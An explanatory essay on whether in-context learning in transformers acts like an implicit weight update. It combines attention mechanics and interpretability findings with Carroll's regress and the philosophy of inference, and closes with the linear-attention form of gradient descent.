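# In-context learning as an implicit weight update in transformers

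## In-context learning, fine-tuning and the parts of a transformer

A language model that receives the text "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" will normally continue it with "Cairo". It will normally do the same after "Map a country to its capital. Egypt:". The first prompt conveys the task only through two demonstrations (input-output examples), and the second only through a stated rule. In both, "Egypt" is the query, the new input to which the model must apply the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) use a slightly longer version of this pair of prompts in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* The model isn't trained between the two runs, so its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same.

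In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from its prompt while its stored weights stay the same. It is usually contrasted with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights.

### Learning from a prompt and learning by training

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Until then, developers usually trained a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuned it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed, put an instruction or some demonstrations before the query, and took the text the model generated next as the answer. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, which was how many fitted in the model's window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece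 of one).

On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was higher than any previous result from fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 did badly on some other tasks. On ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, it did little better than chance even with demonstrations.

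Brown and colleagues meant the word "learning" to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task during the run or recognises one it met in training. They suspected that the answer varies by task. Translation must be learned in training, but unscrambling words might be closer to a task learned during the run. The capitals task is closer to recognition. Nothing about Tokyo or Santiago implies that Egypt's capital is Cairo, so that fact has to come from the weights, and the prompt can only determine which fact about Egypt the model produces.

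Learning from demonstrations and following stated rules also require different training. Davidson and colleagues hold that base models, which have only learned to predict text, can already learn from demonstrations, but that following instructions requires post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. "Requires" is probably a little strong, since GPT-3 was a base model and managed some tasks from an instruction alone. But there is still a difference, which is one reason not to assume that a finding about demonstrations also applies to rules in words.

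A compact way to write the contrast with fine-tuning comes from *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026). Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $D$ for some data about a task. A model that has $D$ in its prompt predicts with

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid D, \text{query}),$$

and a model fine-tuned on $D$ predicts with

$$p_{\theta(D)}(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}).$$

Fine-tuning moves the data $D$ from the condition into the subscript, so $D$ can be discarded afterwards, whereas in-context learning needs $D$ in the context at every run.

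Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. They tested both methods on strings generated by artificial grammars, which no model could have seen before. Eighteen open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, received between 1 and 1,024 strings, either as training data or in the prompt. The researchers then measured how well each model distinguished new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones by giving the grammatical strings a higher probability. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from a different language. In-context learning also varied much more between models, and its success depended on which tokens represented the language's symbols, although the choice of tokens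 doesn't affect the grammar. So if a prompt does work like a weight change, it is not the same change that ordinary fine-tuning on the same strings would make.

### The last token's path through one block

GPT-3 and the other models discussed so far are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then revises these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, and each hidden state contains 12,288 numbers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with no training step.

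The last token of both prompts is the colon after "Egypt". Let $h$ be its hidden state as it enters some block. On its own, $h$ contains little information about Japan or Tokyo. The attention part of the block brings in information from other tokens in four steps.

1. The model multiplies $h$ by a stored matrix to get a query vector, $q = W_Q h$. (The name is an unlucky coincidence: a query vector exists for every token, and has no special tie to the query "Egypt".)
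2. For each token $i$ up to and including the last, it computes a key, $k_i = W_K h_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_V h_i$.
3. It takes the dot product of $q$ with each key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides each of these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
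4. It adds up the values in those shares.

In one line, with the keys and values as the rows of matrices $K$ and $V$ and the query vectors as the rows of $Q$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Suppose only two tokens matter, with scaled scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the result is $(0.88, 0.12)$. Linear attention, a simplification often used in theoretical work, leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores 2 and 0 as multipliers, which gives $(2, 0)$.

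A real attention layer runs many such operations in parallel. Each one is an attention head with its own matrices, and another stored matrix, $W_O$, converts the heads' results back to the length of a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic job as moving information from one token's hidden state to another's.

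The model then adds the output of attention to $h$, where one might have expected it to replace $h$. This addition is the residual connection. The sum goes into the MLP layer, which processes each token's hidden state separately, and a second residual connection adds that result too. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole block is

$$a = h + \text{attention output}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = a + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 a + b_1) + b_2,$$

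where the maximum sets negative entries to zero. (Many later models use a smoother function there.) By the time the MLP layer runs, everything that it can receive about Japan and Tokyo is already inside the single vector $a$.

Vaswani and colleagues mask attention in the part of their network that generates text, so that no token receives anything from later tokens. GPT-style models do this throughout. The keys and values of "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" are therefore the same whether the next word is "Egypt" or "Peru", and a program can compute them once and store them. What the last token takes from them still depends on its query vector. *When Thoughts Become Memory* rewrites the stored keys and values exactly as an update to weights, but the step sizes of this update depend on the query, whereas an ordinary weight has the same value for every query.

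| Fixed once training has ended | Computed afresh for every prompt |
|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ of each attention layer | query vectors, keys, values, softmax shares |
| $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ of each MLP layer | the vector $a$ and the output of the MLP layer |
| the starting vector for each token in the vocabulary | hidden states in every later layer |
| the matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token | the probabilities of the next token |

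Papers often call the softmax shares "attention weights", but they belong in the right-hand column, and a prompt changes them without changing any stored weight. Most of the weights in the left-hand column are in the MLP layers. With the usual inner width of four times that of the hidden state, $W_1$ and $W_2$ together account for about two thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

### From "Egypt" to "Cairo"

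Since hidden states at all depths have the same length, researchers can take one from the middle of the network and decode it as if it came from the last layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this for GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer relative of GPT-3. Their prompt contained one demonstration (France, Paris) and the query Poland. At layer 18, the last token's hidden state decoded to "Poland". The MLP in layer 19 then added a vector, and the sum decoded to "Warsaw".

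They then saved the added vector and used it to replace the MLP outputs of several late layers while the model processed nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Without the replacement, the model would predict "China". With it, the top prediction became "Beijing". The effect was weaker across all countries. The correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and came first in 21.3% of cases. Still, a vector taken from a run about Poland was somewhat effective at making the model predict the capitals of other countries. The mechanism seems to play no part when the answer is already in the prompt, where removing some of the MLP layers only slightly reduces performance.

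*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also finds an MLP layer that moves the last hidden state from country to capital, but warns against generalising to other layers. The conversion does not always happen there. For the prompt "The capital of France is", *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces most of the behaviour to attention heads that read from the token "France" and extract the capital, using what early MLP layers have built up at that token.

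*MicroLens* (2026) follows a longer chain, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. "Texas" first appears in the hidden state of "Dallas", and the last token later copies it from there. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento". But for cities outside the United States, the capital becomes readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital. So the phrase "the model applies the capital-of rule" may describe several different computations. In all of them, the stored matrices stay constant and only the vectors passing through them change.

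### Matrices, outer products and a gradient step

The claim that a prompt acts like a weight change is a claim about matrices, and it needs only three operations.

A matrix acts on a vector by taking the dot product of each of its rows with that vector:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 3 \\ 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

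Every $W$ above does this to a hidden state, on a much larger scale.

An outer product builds a matrix out of two vectors, by multiplying each entry of the first with each entry of the second. For $u = (3,1)$ and $v = (1,2)$,

$$uv^T = \begin{bmatrix} 3\cdot 1 & 3\cdot 2 \\ 1\cdot 1 & 1\cdot 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Such a matrix has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of $u$. The multiple is the dot product of the input with $v$. The input $(1,2)$ gives 5 times $u$, or $(15,5)$, while the input $(2,-1)$, at right angles to $v$, gives $(0,0)$. Adding $uv^T$ to a weight matrix therefore pushes the output towards $u$ for inputs that resemble $v$, and leaves the output unchanged for inputs at right angles to $v$.

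Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. For example, with a single weight $w = 1$, an input $x = 2$ and a target $y = 6$, the output $wx$ is 2 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ is 8. The gradient is $(wx-y)x = -8$, so with a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the new weight is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88.

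For a matrix $W$ the same calculation gives the gradient $(Wx-y)x^T$, which is an outer product of the error and the input. Start from a $W$ full of zeros, with input $x = (1,2)$ and target $y = (3,1)$. One step at learning rate 0.1 adds one tenth of the matrix $uv^T$ above:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{new}}\,x = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

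halfway to the target. For a layer of this simple kind, then, learning from one example means adding one rank-one matrix. This is why people who find outer products in the formulas for attention start to think of training. The form alone is weak evidence, however. Every rank-one matrix is an outer product of something with something, and it takes a further argument to show that one of the two vectors is an error which the step reduces.

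### A changed vector or a changed matrix

A prompt changes the vector that enters a layer, while fine-tuning changes the layer's matrix. The layer's output is a product of the two, so a prompt and a weight change could in principle have exactly the same effect, just as doubling either number in $2 \times 3$ gives 12. This raises the question of whether a rule given in a prompt comes to work like one of the model's weights or stays a premise that the model refers to each time.

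Proofs are one source of evidence. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a forward pass with a prompt gives the same output as a pass without the prompt but with altered MLP weights. They call the alteration implicit because the second pass is "never performed on the hardware". Such a theorem establishes that the two outputs are equal, but not how the model produces either.

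Other researchers train small transformers on toy problems, mainly linear regression. For these problems, they can write down weights that would make the transformer perform gradient descent, then check whether training finds them. However, the results may not carry over to models trained on much of the internet.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning and explicit fine-tuning behave similarly in several respects when large models perform real tasks, though similar behaviour can have different causes.

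Interventions on hidden states give more direct evidence about the mechanism. Adding a vector, known as a task vector or function vector, to a model's hidden state can make the model perform a task without any demonstration in the prompt. In one example from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J with a country-capital vector added to its hidden state continues "When you think of Egypt, you think of" with Cairo, the pyramids and the Nile.

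The most literal approach is to convert a prompt into weights by fitting one fixed change to the matrices, then delete the prompt and check which new queries the model still answers as if the prompt were there.

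## Premises and rules of inference: Carroll's regress and four tests

A reasoner can hold a rule in two ways: as a statement to reason from, or as a way of getting from one statement to the next. If a model goes on answering with capitals after someone deletes the prompt, the rule may have become part of the model in either way. The standard puzzle about this difference is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a three-page dialogue published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. Nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), but it is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic.

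### The Tortoise's list

Achilles writes a small piece of Euclid in his notebook:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

Z follows from A and B, but the Tortoise points out that two kinds of reader might still not accept Z. The first thinks the step is valid but doubts A or B. The second accepts A and B but not the hypothetical "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise offers to play the second reader and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

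Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it in the notebook as C. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. That is another hypothetical, so the Tortoise wants it written down as D, and the next one as E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

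With $C_1$ for "if A and B, then Z", each later entry has the form

$$C_{n+1} = (A \land B \land C_1 \land \dots \land C_n) \rightarrow Z.$$

The Tortoise accepts every line and has all the information needed to conclude Z. Z follows from the first two lines, and each later line is a true statement about what follows from the lines above it. But the Tortoise never takes the step of inferring Z, and Achilles can't supply that step by writing, because a written description of it is another line in the notebook.

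### Acting on a rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle retold the story with a more sincere character, a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this, recites it along with the premises, and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle argues that the teacher wrongly treats knowing how to reason as knowing more truths. Similarly, a bad chess player could memorise every maxim that a good player can think of and still play badly.

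For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation. A reasoner's rules are "the rails of his thinking, not extra termini of it". He thinks written rules still help beginners, and that logicians get them by studying people who already reason well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and rationality, makes a similar point about minds in general in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He argues that a mind needs a "dynamic", such as a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process, so it never reaches Y, however many premises it is given. Writing a dynamic on paper doesn't work either, because the paper will just lie there. One commenter objects that the mind would then need a second dynamic to run the first, and a third to run the second. The reply in the comments is that "dynamics don't say things; they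 do things", so the regress starts only when someone turns the process back into a statement.

So a reasoner must act on some rule without first adding it to the premises. Many philosophers go further and conclude that knowing a logical rule is fundamentally a disposition to infer in a certain way, not knowledge that something is the case. In *Propositions, Dispositions and Logical Knowledge*, Besson (2010) rejects this view and the regress argument behind it, and holds that to know a logical rule is to know a proposition. In *Knowing how to reason logically* (Besson, 2021), she argues that Ryle's account fails to explain how ordinary reasoners use their knowledge when they reason, and does little to avoid the regress. The alternative she sketches is still Rylean in spirit.

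Carroll's regress shows that accepting statements isn't enough to draw an inference but, as Besson points out, it leaves open the form in which a reasoner holds the rule behind the inference. Similarly, a recipe needs a cook, but the cook's knowledge of the recipe may still be knowledge of its content. So the fact that a rule in a prompt governs a model's output doesn't show that the rule has stopped being a statement and become a disposition.

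### What it takes to infer

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet. Inference like this requires more than one thought directly causing another. A habitual depressive may think "I am having so much fun" and be led straight to the thought that there is a lot of suffering in the world, without inferring the second from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition: a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that.

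It is hard to say what this taking consists in. Suppose it is a belief that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Adding that belief to the premises starts Carroll's regress, so it must stay in the background. But a background belief differs from a premise only in that the thinker doesn't base the conclusion on it, and an account of inference should explain what it is to base a conclusion on something. This makes it hard to settle by definition whether a rule in a prompt is a premise.

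Boghossian then tries to explain taking as following a rule, such as the rule to answer every email as soon as it arrives. A person can conform to this rule by accident, but they follow it only if they answer because of the rule, which seems to require a mental state that represents it. If they consult that state, they must reason that the rule calls for an answer, that an email has arrived, and that they should therefore answer it. This is an inference, so the regress returns. In his view, replacing the state with a bare disposition to answer doesn't help, because following the rule is supposed to explain the disposition.

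He also considers an unconscious state that encodes the rule and triggers the conclusion automatically. He allows that fast, automatic reasoning may work this way, but not the reasoning a person does knowingly. In the end he treats rule-following as a notion that nobody can analyse further.

Others think he asks too much. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we don't need the condition to understand inference. *Reasoning without regress* finds several attempts to escape Carroll's problem inadequate and concludes that the initial case for letting inference be "blind" is strong.

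*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) develops a view of this kind, on which the core of inference is a transition between thoughts, guided by a rule built into the architecture of the mind. The thinker needn't be aware of the rule. The paper cites an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), whose subjects saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that they didn't notice it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the first statement contained both. So people can apply a conditional they have just read without consciously consulting it. An automatic response to a stated rule therefore doesn't show that the rule has stopped being a premise.

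Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a contrast very close to the one between a weight and a premise. One system could move from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" as a fixed routine. Another could store the sentence "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and apply modus ponens, the general rule for inferring q from p and "if p then q". On a rainy day the two give the same output. But if someone tells the second system that the stored sentence is false, it has reason to stop making the inference, while the first has no stored sentence to give up.

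### A rule that arrives as text

The prompt "Map a country to its capital. Egypt:" fits Carroll's pattern fairly well. The stated rule and the query correspond to A and B, and the output "Cairo" corresponds to Z. A user could add "Follow the instruction above", and then "Follow the instruction to follow the instruction above". If the weights still had their random values from before training, none of these lines would bring the output closer to "Cairo". Such a line may help with a trained model, but only because training has made the model respond to lines like it. In the notation $p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid D, \text{query})$, each added line lengthens $D$, but nothing in $D$ can replace $\theta$.

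This leaves open what the rule becomes once the model has processed it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes rules of inference as machines that take axioms as input, and adds that one can then ask how to program the machines by feeding them certain axioms. Ordinary computers work like this. A program arrives as data, and running it always requires a processor, which is consistent with Carroll's moral. An interpreter may reread each line every time it comes up, while a compiler translates the lines once into instructions that the processor executes directly, without returning to the original text.

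A prompt could work either way. The model might refer back to the rule for each query, or reading the rule might put the model into a state in which "Egypt" leads to "Cairo" with no further use of the rule. Another commenter on the essay doubts that the two are sharply distinct, because for a programmable mind, communicating a proposition is not clearly different from physically setting something in motion.

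### Four tests

Even without a definition, we can ask what an experimenter would observe in each case. The four tests below use such observations to check the distinction. They are not an established set, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones.

In the removal test, the experimenter deletes the rule's text, keeps only some internal state, and checks whether the output still follows the rule. For the capitals rule, this means running the model on the full prompt, saving some of its vectors, and inserting them into a run on a bare "Egypt:". A fair test compares the result with a run that has neither the text nor the vectors, since the model might answer "Cairo" anyway. The amount saved also matters. If the rule takes eight tokens, all its keys and values in a model of GPT-3's size are about 19 million numbers, whereas one hidden state has 12,288.

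A state passes the single-state test if it is fixed before the query is known and works for every query. A weight matrix passes because the same matrix is used for Egypt and for Peru. If the experimenter has to compute a new state for each country, the state may contain the answer rather than the rule. The vector that Merullo and colleagues took from a run about Poland passes only partially, since it only sometimes put the right capital first for other countries. The test also applies to the exact theorems that rewrite a prompt as a weight change, because a change that is different for every query isn't much like a stored rule.

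Ordinary prompts fail the persistence test, which requires a rule to keep operating after the conversation that contained it ends. Fine-tuned weights pass. Some chat programs save notes about a user and paste them into later prompts, so a rule in those notes can still operate the next day, but only because the program has supplied it again as text. The test also measures how long a rule lasts more than how it works. If an engineer changed a model's weights and reversed the change an hour later, the change would fail, even though the altered weights worked like any others during that hour.

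In the flexible-use test, by contrast, a pass counts in favour of a premise. The test is whether the model can report the rule, reverse it, suspend it, or combine it with other statements. Ryle gives an example of failure. A man can recite a list of road distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley, but when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle calls this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

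For the capitals rule, an experimenter could ask the model what it will do before any country appears, or give it "Cairo" and ask for the matching input. They could also tell it to give the currency instead for African countries. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a related difference between inference and association. Someone who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association between bananas and yellow doesn't respond to evidence, and weakens only when one keeps appearing without the other. If a model drops a rule after one sentence, it is using the rule more like a premise than if it needs many new training examples to drop it.

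The flexible-use test is easy to run badly. If the rule's text is still in the prompt, the model may report the rule from the text while some other state determines its answers. A model that has already given five capitals can also work out the rule from its own output. Even if the test avoids both problems, a pass doesn't prove that the model consults a statement, since skills can be flexible too. Ryle contrasts a circus seal, drilled to do tricks, with a recruit who has learned to read maps and can find and correct his own mistakes.

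### A note in shorthand

Suppose a clerk receives the capitals rule on a sheet of paper, copies it into a notebook as three strokes of shorthand, and burns the sheet. The note passes the removal test because the rule survives the loss of its original text. It also passes the single-state test because the same three strokes, written before any country comes in, serve for every country. But the clerk works just as before, reading the strokes whenever a country comes in and doing what they require.

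Transformers routinely produce something like this note. Once a program has stored the keys and values of the rule's tokens, it can delete the text, and the model will answer any query exactly as it would have with the text in place. The stored rule therefore passes the first two tests perfectly, but attention still reads from it for every new query. A single vector is a more interesting result because it is much smaller, but it can still serve as a note. The same is true of the instruction vectors that researchers have extracted from rules in words. If inserting one makes a model do the task, the vector carries enough information to start the task, but later layers may still be reading it as a premise.

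A note can be recognized by how flexibly it can be used. The clerk can follow the strokes, but can also tell a colleague what they mean, do the opposite, or ignore them for a day. Being read can't be the whole difference between a note and a weight, because a chip reads weights from memory too, and everything in a computer would then be a note. Persistence doesn't distinguish them either, since the notebook may stay on the desk for years.

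### Between a weight and a premise

For the four tests, a premise need only be a state with some content that the model can use in several different ways. Boghossian's account is stricter. It defines a premise as something that a thinker takes to support a conclusion, and it is doubtful whether a language model takes anything to support anything. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses this requirement alongside Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's less demanding account, and points out that the latter does not require the built-in rules to be good ones.

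A rule in a prompt might still act as a switch rather than become a weight or a premise. In Ryle's image of rails, training would already have laid many tracks, and the prompt would only select one. This is quite plausible for the capitals rule, since the weights must already link Egypt to Cairo. A switch could pass the removal and single-state tests but fail the other two. It doesn't add a new routine to the model, which training can do, and it contains no statement that the model could reverse or combine with others.

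Another possibility is the automatic state that Boghossian considers, which represents the rule, as a premise does, but brings about the conclusion without anyone consulting it. Even if the capitals rule did become a fixed routine, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't count applying it as inference. They require logical rules, which hold whatever the subject matter, and a rule about countries is more like their fixed routine about rain.

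Several of these may be present in the same run. The rule's text can remain available to attention while a vector derived from it acts in later layers. An experimenter who removes the text and sees no change can't conclude that the text did nothing, because the vector may have been enough by itself. Likewise, if removing only the vector changes nothing, the text may have been enough. To find out what each contributes, the experimenter has to remove each alone and then both together.

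## How attention can carry out a gradient step, and whether small trained transformers do

Linear regression is the easiest task for checking whether a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change. Each prompt has its own hidden $W$. It contains demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ that follow the rule $y = Wx$, and then a query $x_q$ for which the model must predict $y$. With the capitals rule, the prompt may only select a link that the weights already contain. That is hardly possible here because the model was not trained on this particular $W$, so whatever it gets right about $W$ must come from the demonstrations.

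In 2022 and 2023, several groups showed that a transformer can solve such problems by gradient descent within a single forward pass, and that small transformers trained on these problems can learn to do something very close to it. The identity behind these results is older and can be derived in a few lines.

### One sum, two orders of multiplication

As the loss, take half the average squared error on the demonstrations:

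$$L(W) = \frac{\|y_1 - Wx_1\|^2 + \dots + \|y_N - Wx_N\|^2}{2N}.$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^T,$$

which is one outer product of error and input for each demonstration. To see what the change does to the query, multiply it by $x_q$. For any error $e$ and input $x$, $(e\,x^T)\,x_q$ equals $e\,(x^Tx_q)$, so we can take the dot products first:

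$$\Delta W\,x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - Wx_i)\,(x_i^Tx_q).$$

The right-hand side is linear attention. The keys are the demonstration inputs $x_i$, the query is $x_q$, the scores are the dot products of each key with the query, and the values are the errors times $\eta/N$.

Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ with a single weight $w$ that starts at 0, the demonstrations are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the step size is 0.1 and the query is 3. Gradient descent changes $w$ by $0.05 \times (2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 0.5$, and then predicts $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Attention computes the scores $1\cdot 3 = 3$ and $2\cdot 3 = 6$, multiplies them by the values $0.05\cdot 2 = 0.1$ and $0.05\cdot 4 = 0.2$, and adds the results to get $0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5$ without computing the updated weight. If the next query is 5, gradient descent can reuse the updated weight to predict $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$, while attention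 goes back to both demonstrations and computes $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$.

These predictions are poor, since the demonstrations follow $y = 2x$ and the right answers are 6 and 10. One small step moves the weight only a quarter of the way from 0 to 2.

The example is also slightly misleading. The formula uses errors, but when the weight is zero, the errors are just the targets. The attention layer only adds up the targets, weighted by how well their inputs match the query, and never computes an error. A single gradient descent step from zero is therefore the same as a plain correlation of inputs with outputs, and the two start to differ at the second step.

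### Fast weights

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, had already described linear attention as a changing weight matrix. They showed that it is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a network with slowly trained weights writes the "fast weights" of another network while it runs. Each token adds one outer product of a value and a key to the fast weight matrix $F$, which then acts on the query vector $q$:

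$$F_t = F_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad \text{output} = F_t\,q.$$

In the example, $F$ is 0.1 after the first demonstration and 0.5 after the second. A program that stores $F$ can delete the demonstrations. Some ways of running the layer calculate the value 0.5 and others don't, but they all compute the same function.

The matrix has a fixed size, whereas a list of keys and values grows with the prompt. This saves memory but limits how much the layer can hold. If keys have length $d$, at most $d$ of them can be at right angles to one another. With more keys, the stored values start to interfere. Schlag and colleagues point out this capacity limit and give a variant that uses the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what $F$ already returns for that key. This update does depend on an error. With a step size of 0.1, it would move $w$ from 0 to 0.2 after $(1,2)$.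 For the next example, $(2,4)$, the weight would predict 0.4, so the update would use an error of 3.6 and move $w$ to 0.92.

In *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, Irie and Gershman describe fast weights as a short-term memory and connect them with models of how synapses change in the brain. On this reading, a demonstration in the prompt actually changes a weight, but only for as long as the program keeps $F$.

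The rewriting also works in the other direction. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from an ordinary linear layer after training. Gradient descent has added one outer product for each of its $T$ training examples, so its output for an input $x$ is

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t^Tx),$$

where $W_0$ contains the weights before training, $x_t$ is a training input and $e_t$ is the error signal for it, including the step size. The trained layer therefore behaves exactly like the untrained layer plus linear attention over everything it saw in training. The mathematics goes back to the 1960s. Storing all the examples is impractical for large networks, but Irie and colleagues did it for small ones, to see which training examples contribute to a given prediction.

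This bears on whether a rule in a prompt becomes a weight or stays a premise. A trained layer is exactly equivalent to a system that consults the training data every time it runs, yet hardly anyone would say that the layer itself does so. Similarly, being able to rewrite attention over a prompt as a weight matrix doesn't show that the model has stopped reading the prompt. In the linear case, however, demonstrations do pass the removal test and the single-state test, because we can delete them, keep $\Delta W$, and get the same answer to every query.

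### A layer built by hand

A real attention layer has only its stored matrices to work with, so someone has to check that a suitable choice of them exists. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote one down. Each demonstration is a single token that holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and with starting weights $W_0 = 0$ the query is the token $(x_q, 0)$. The matrices are

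$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and drop $y$, so the scores are dot products of inputs. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, which is the error with its sign reversed, and the output matrix multiplies by the step size. Keys and values come only from the demonstrations.

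The layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query. In each token it replaces $y_j$ by $y_j - \Delta W x_j$. For a demonstration, this leaves the error that remains after the step. For the query, it leaves the prediction with a minus sign, which a final multiplication by $-1$ removes. With the same numbers as before, the $y$ entries change as follows:

| | token for (1, 2) | token for (2, 4) | token for query 3 | prediction | weight that would predict this |
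|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after one layer | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| after two layers | 1.125 | 2.25 | −2.625 | 2.625 | 0.875 |

The second layer has the same matrices as the first, but its values come from the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. A layer that only correlated inputs with the original targets would have raised the prediction by another 1.5, to 3. So a stack of these layers performs gradient descent, with one step per layer. However, no token contains the weights in the last column. This construction changes the data instead of updating the weights as ordinary gradient descent does.

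### What training finds

Training need not produce such weights just because they exist, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems. Each problem had ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs, and none was repeated. The training loss measured only the error on the query, so the layer was not explicitly trained to use gradients.

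They chose the step size that made the hand-built layer do best on 10,000 problems, then compared that layer with the trained one on another 10,000. The two layers made almost the same predictions. The researchers also measured how each layer's prediction changes as the query changes, which for a linear function gives the implied weight vector. These measurements also agreed almost perfectly.

Two methods can agree in this way and still work differently, so the researchers also looked at the trained matrices. The scale of these matrices is arbitrary, since doubling one and halving another doesn't change the layer's output. After correcting for this, the researchers could see by eye that the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones. A layer with the average of both sets of weights also had the same loss as a layer with either set.

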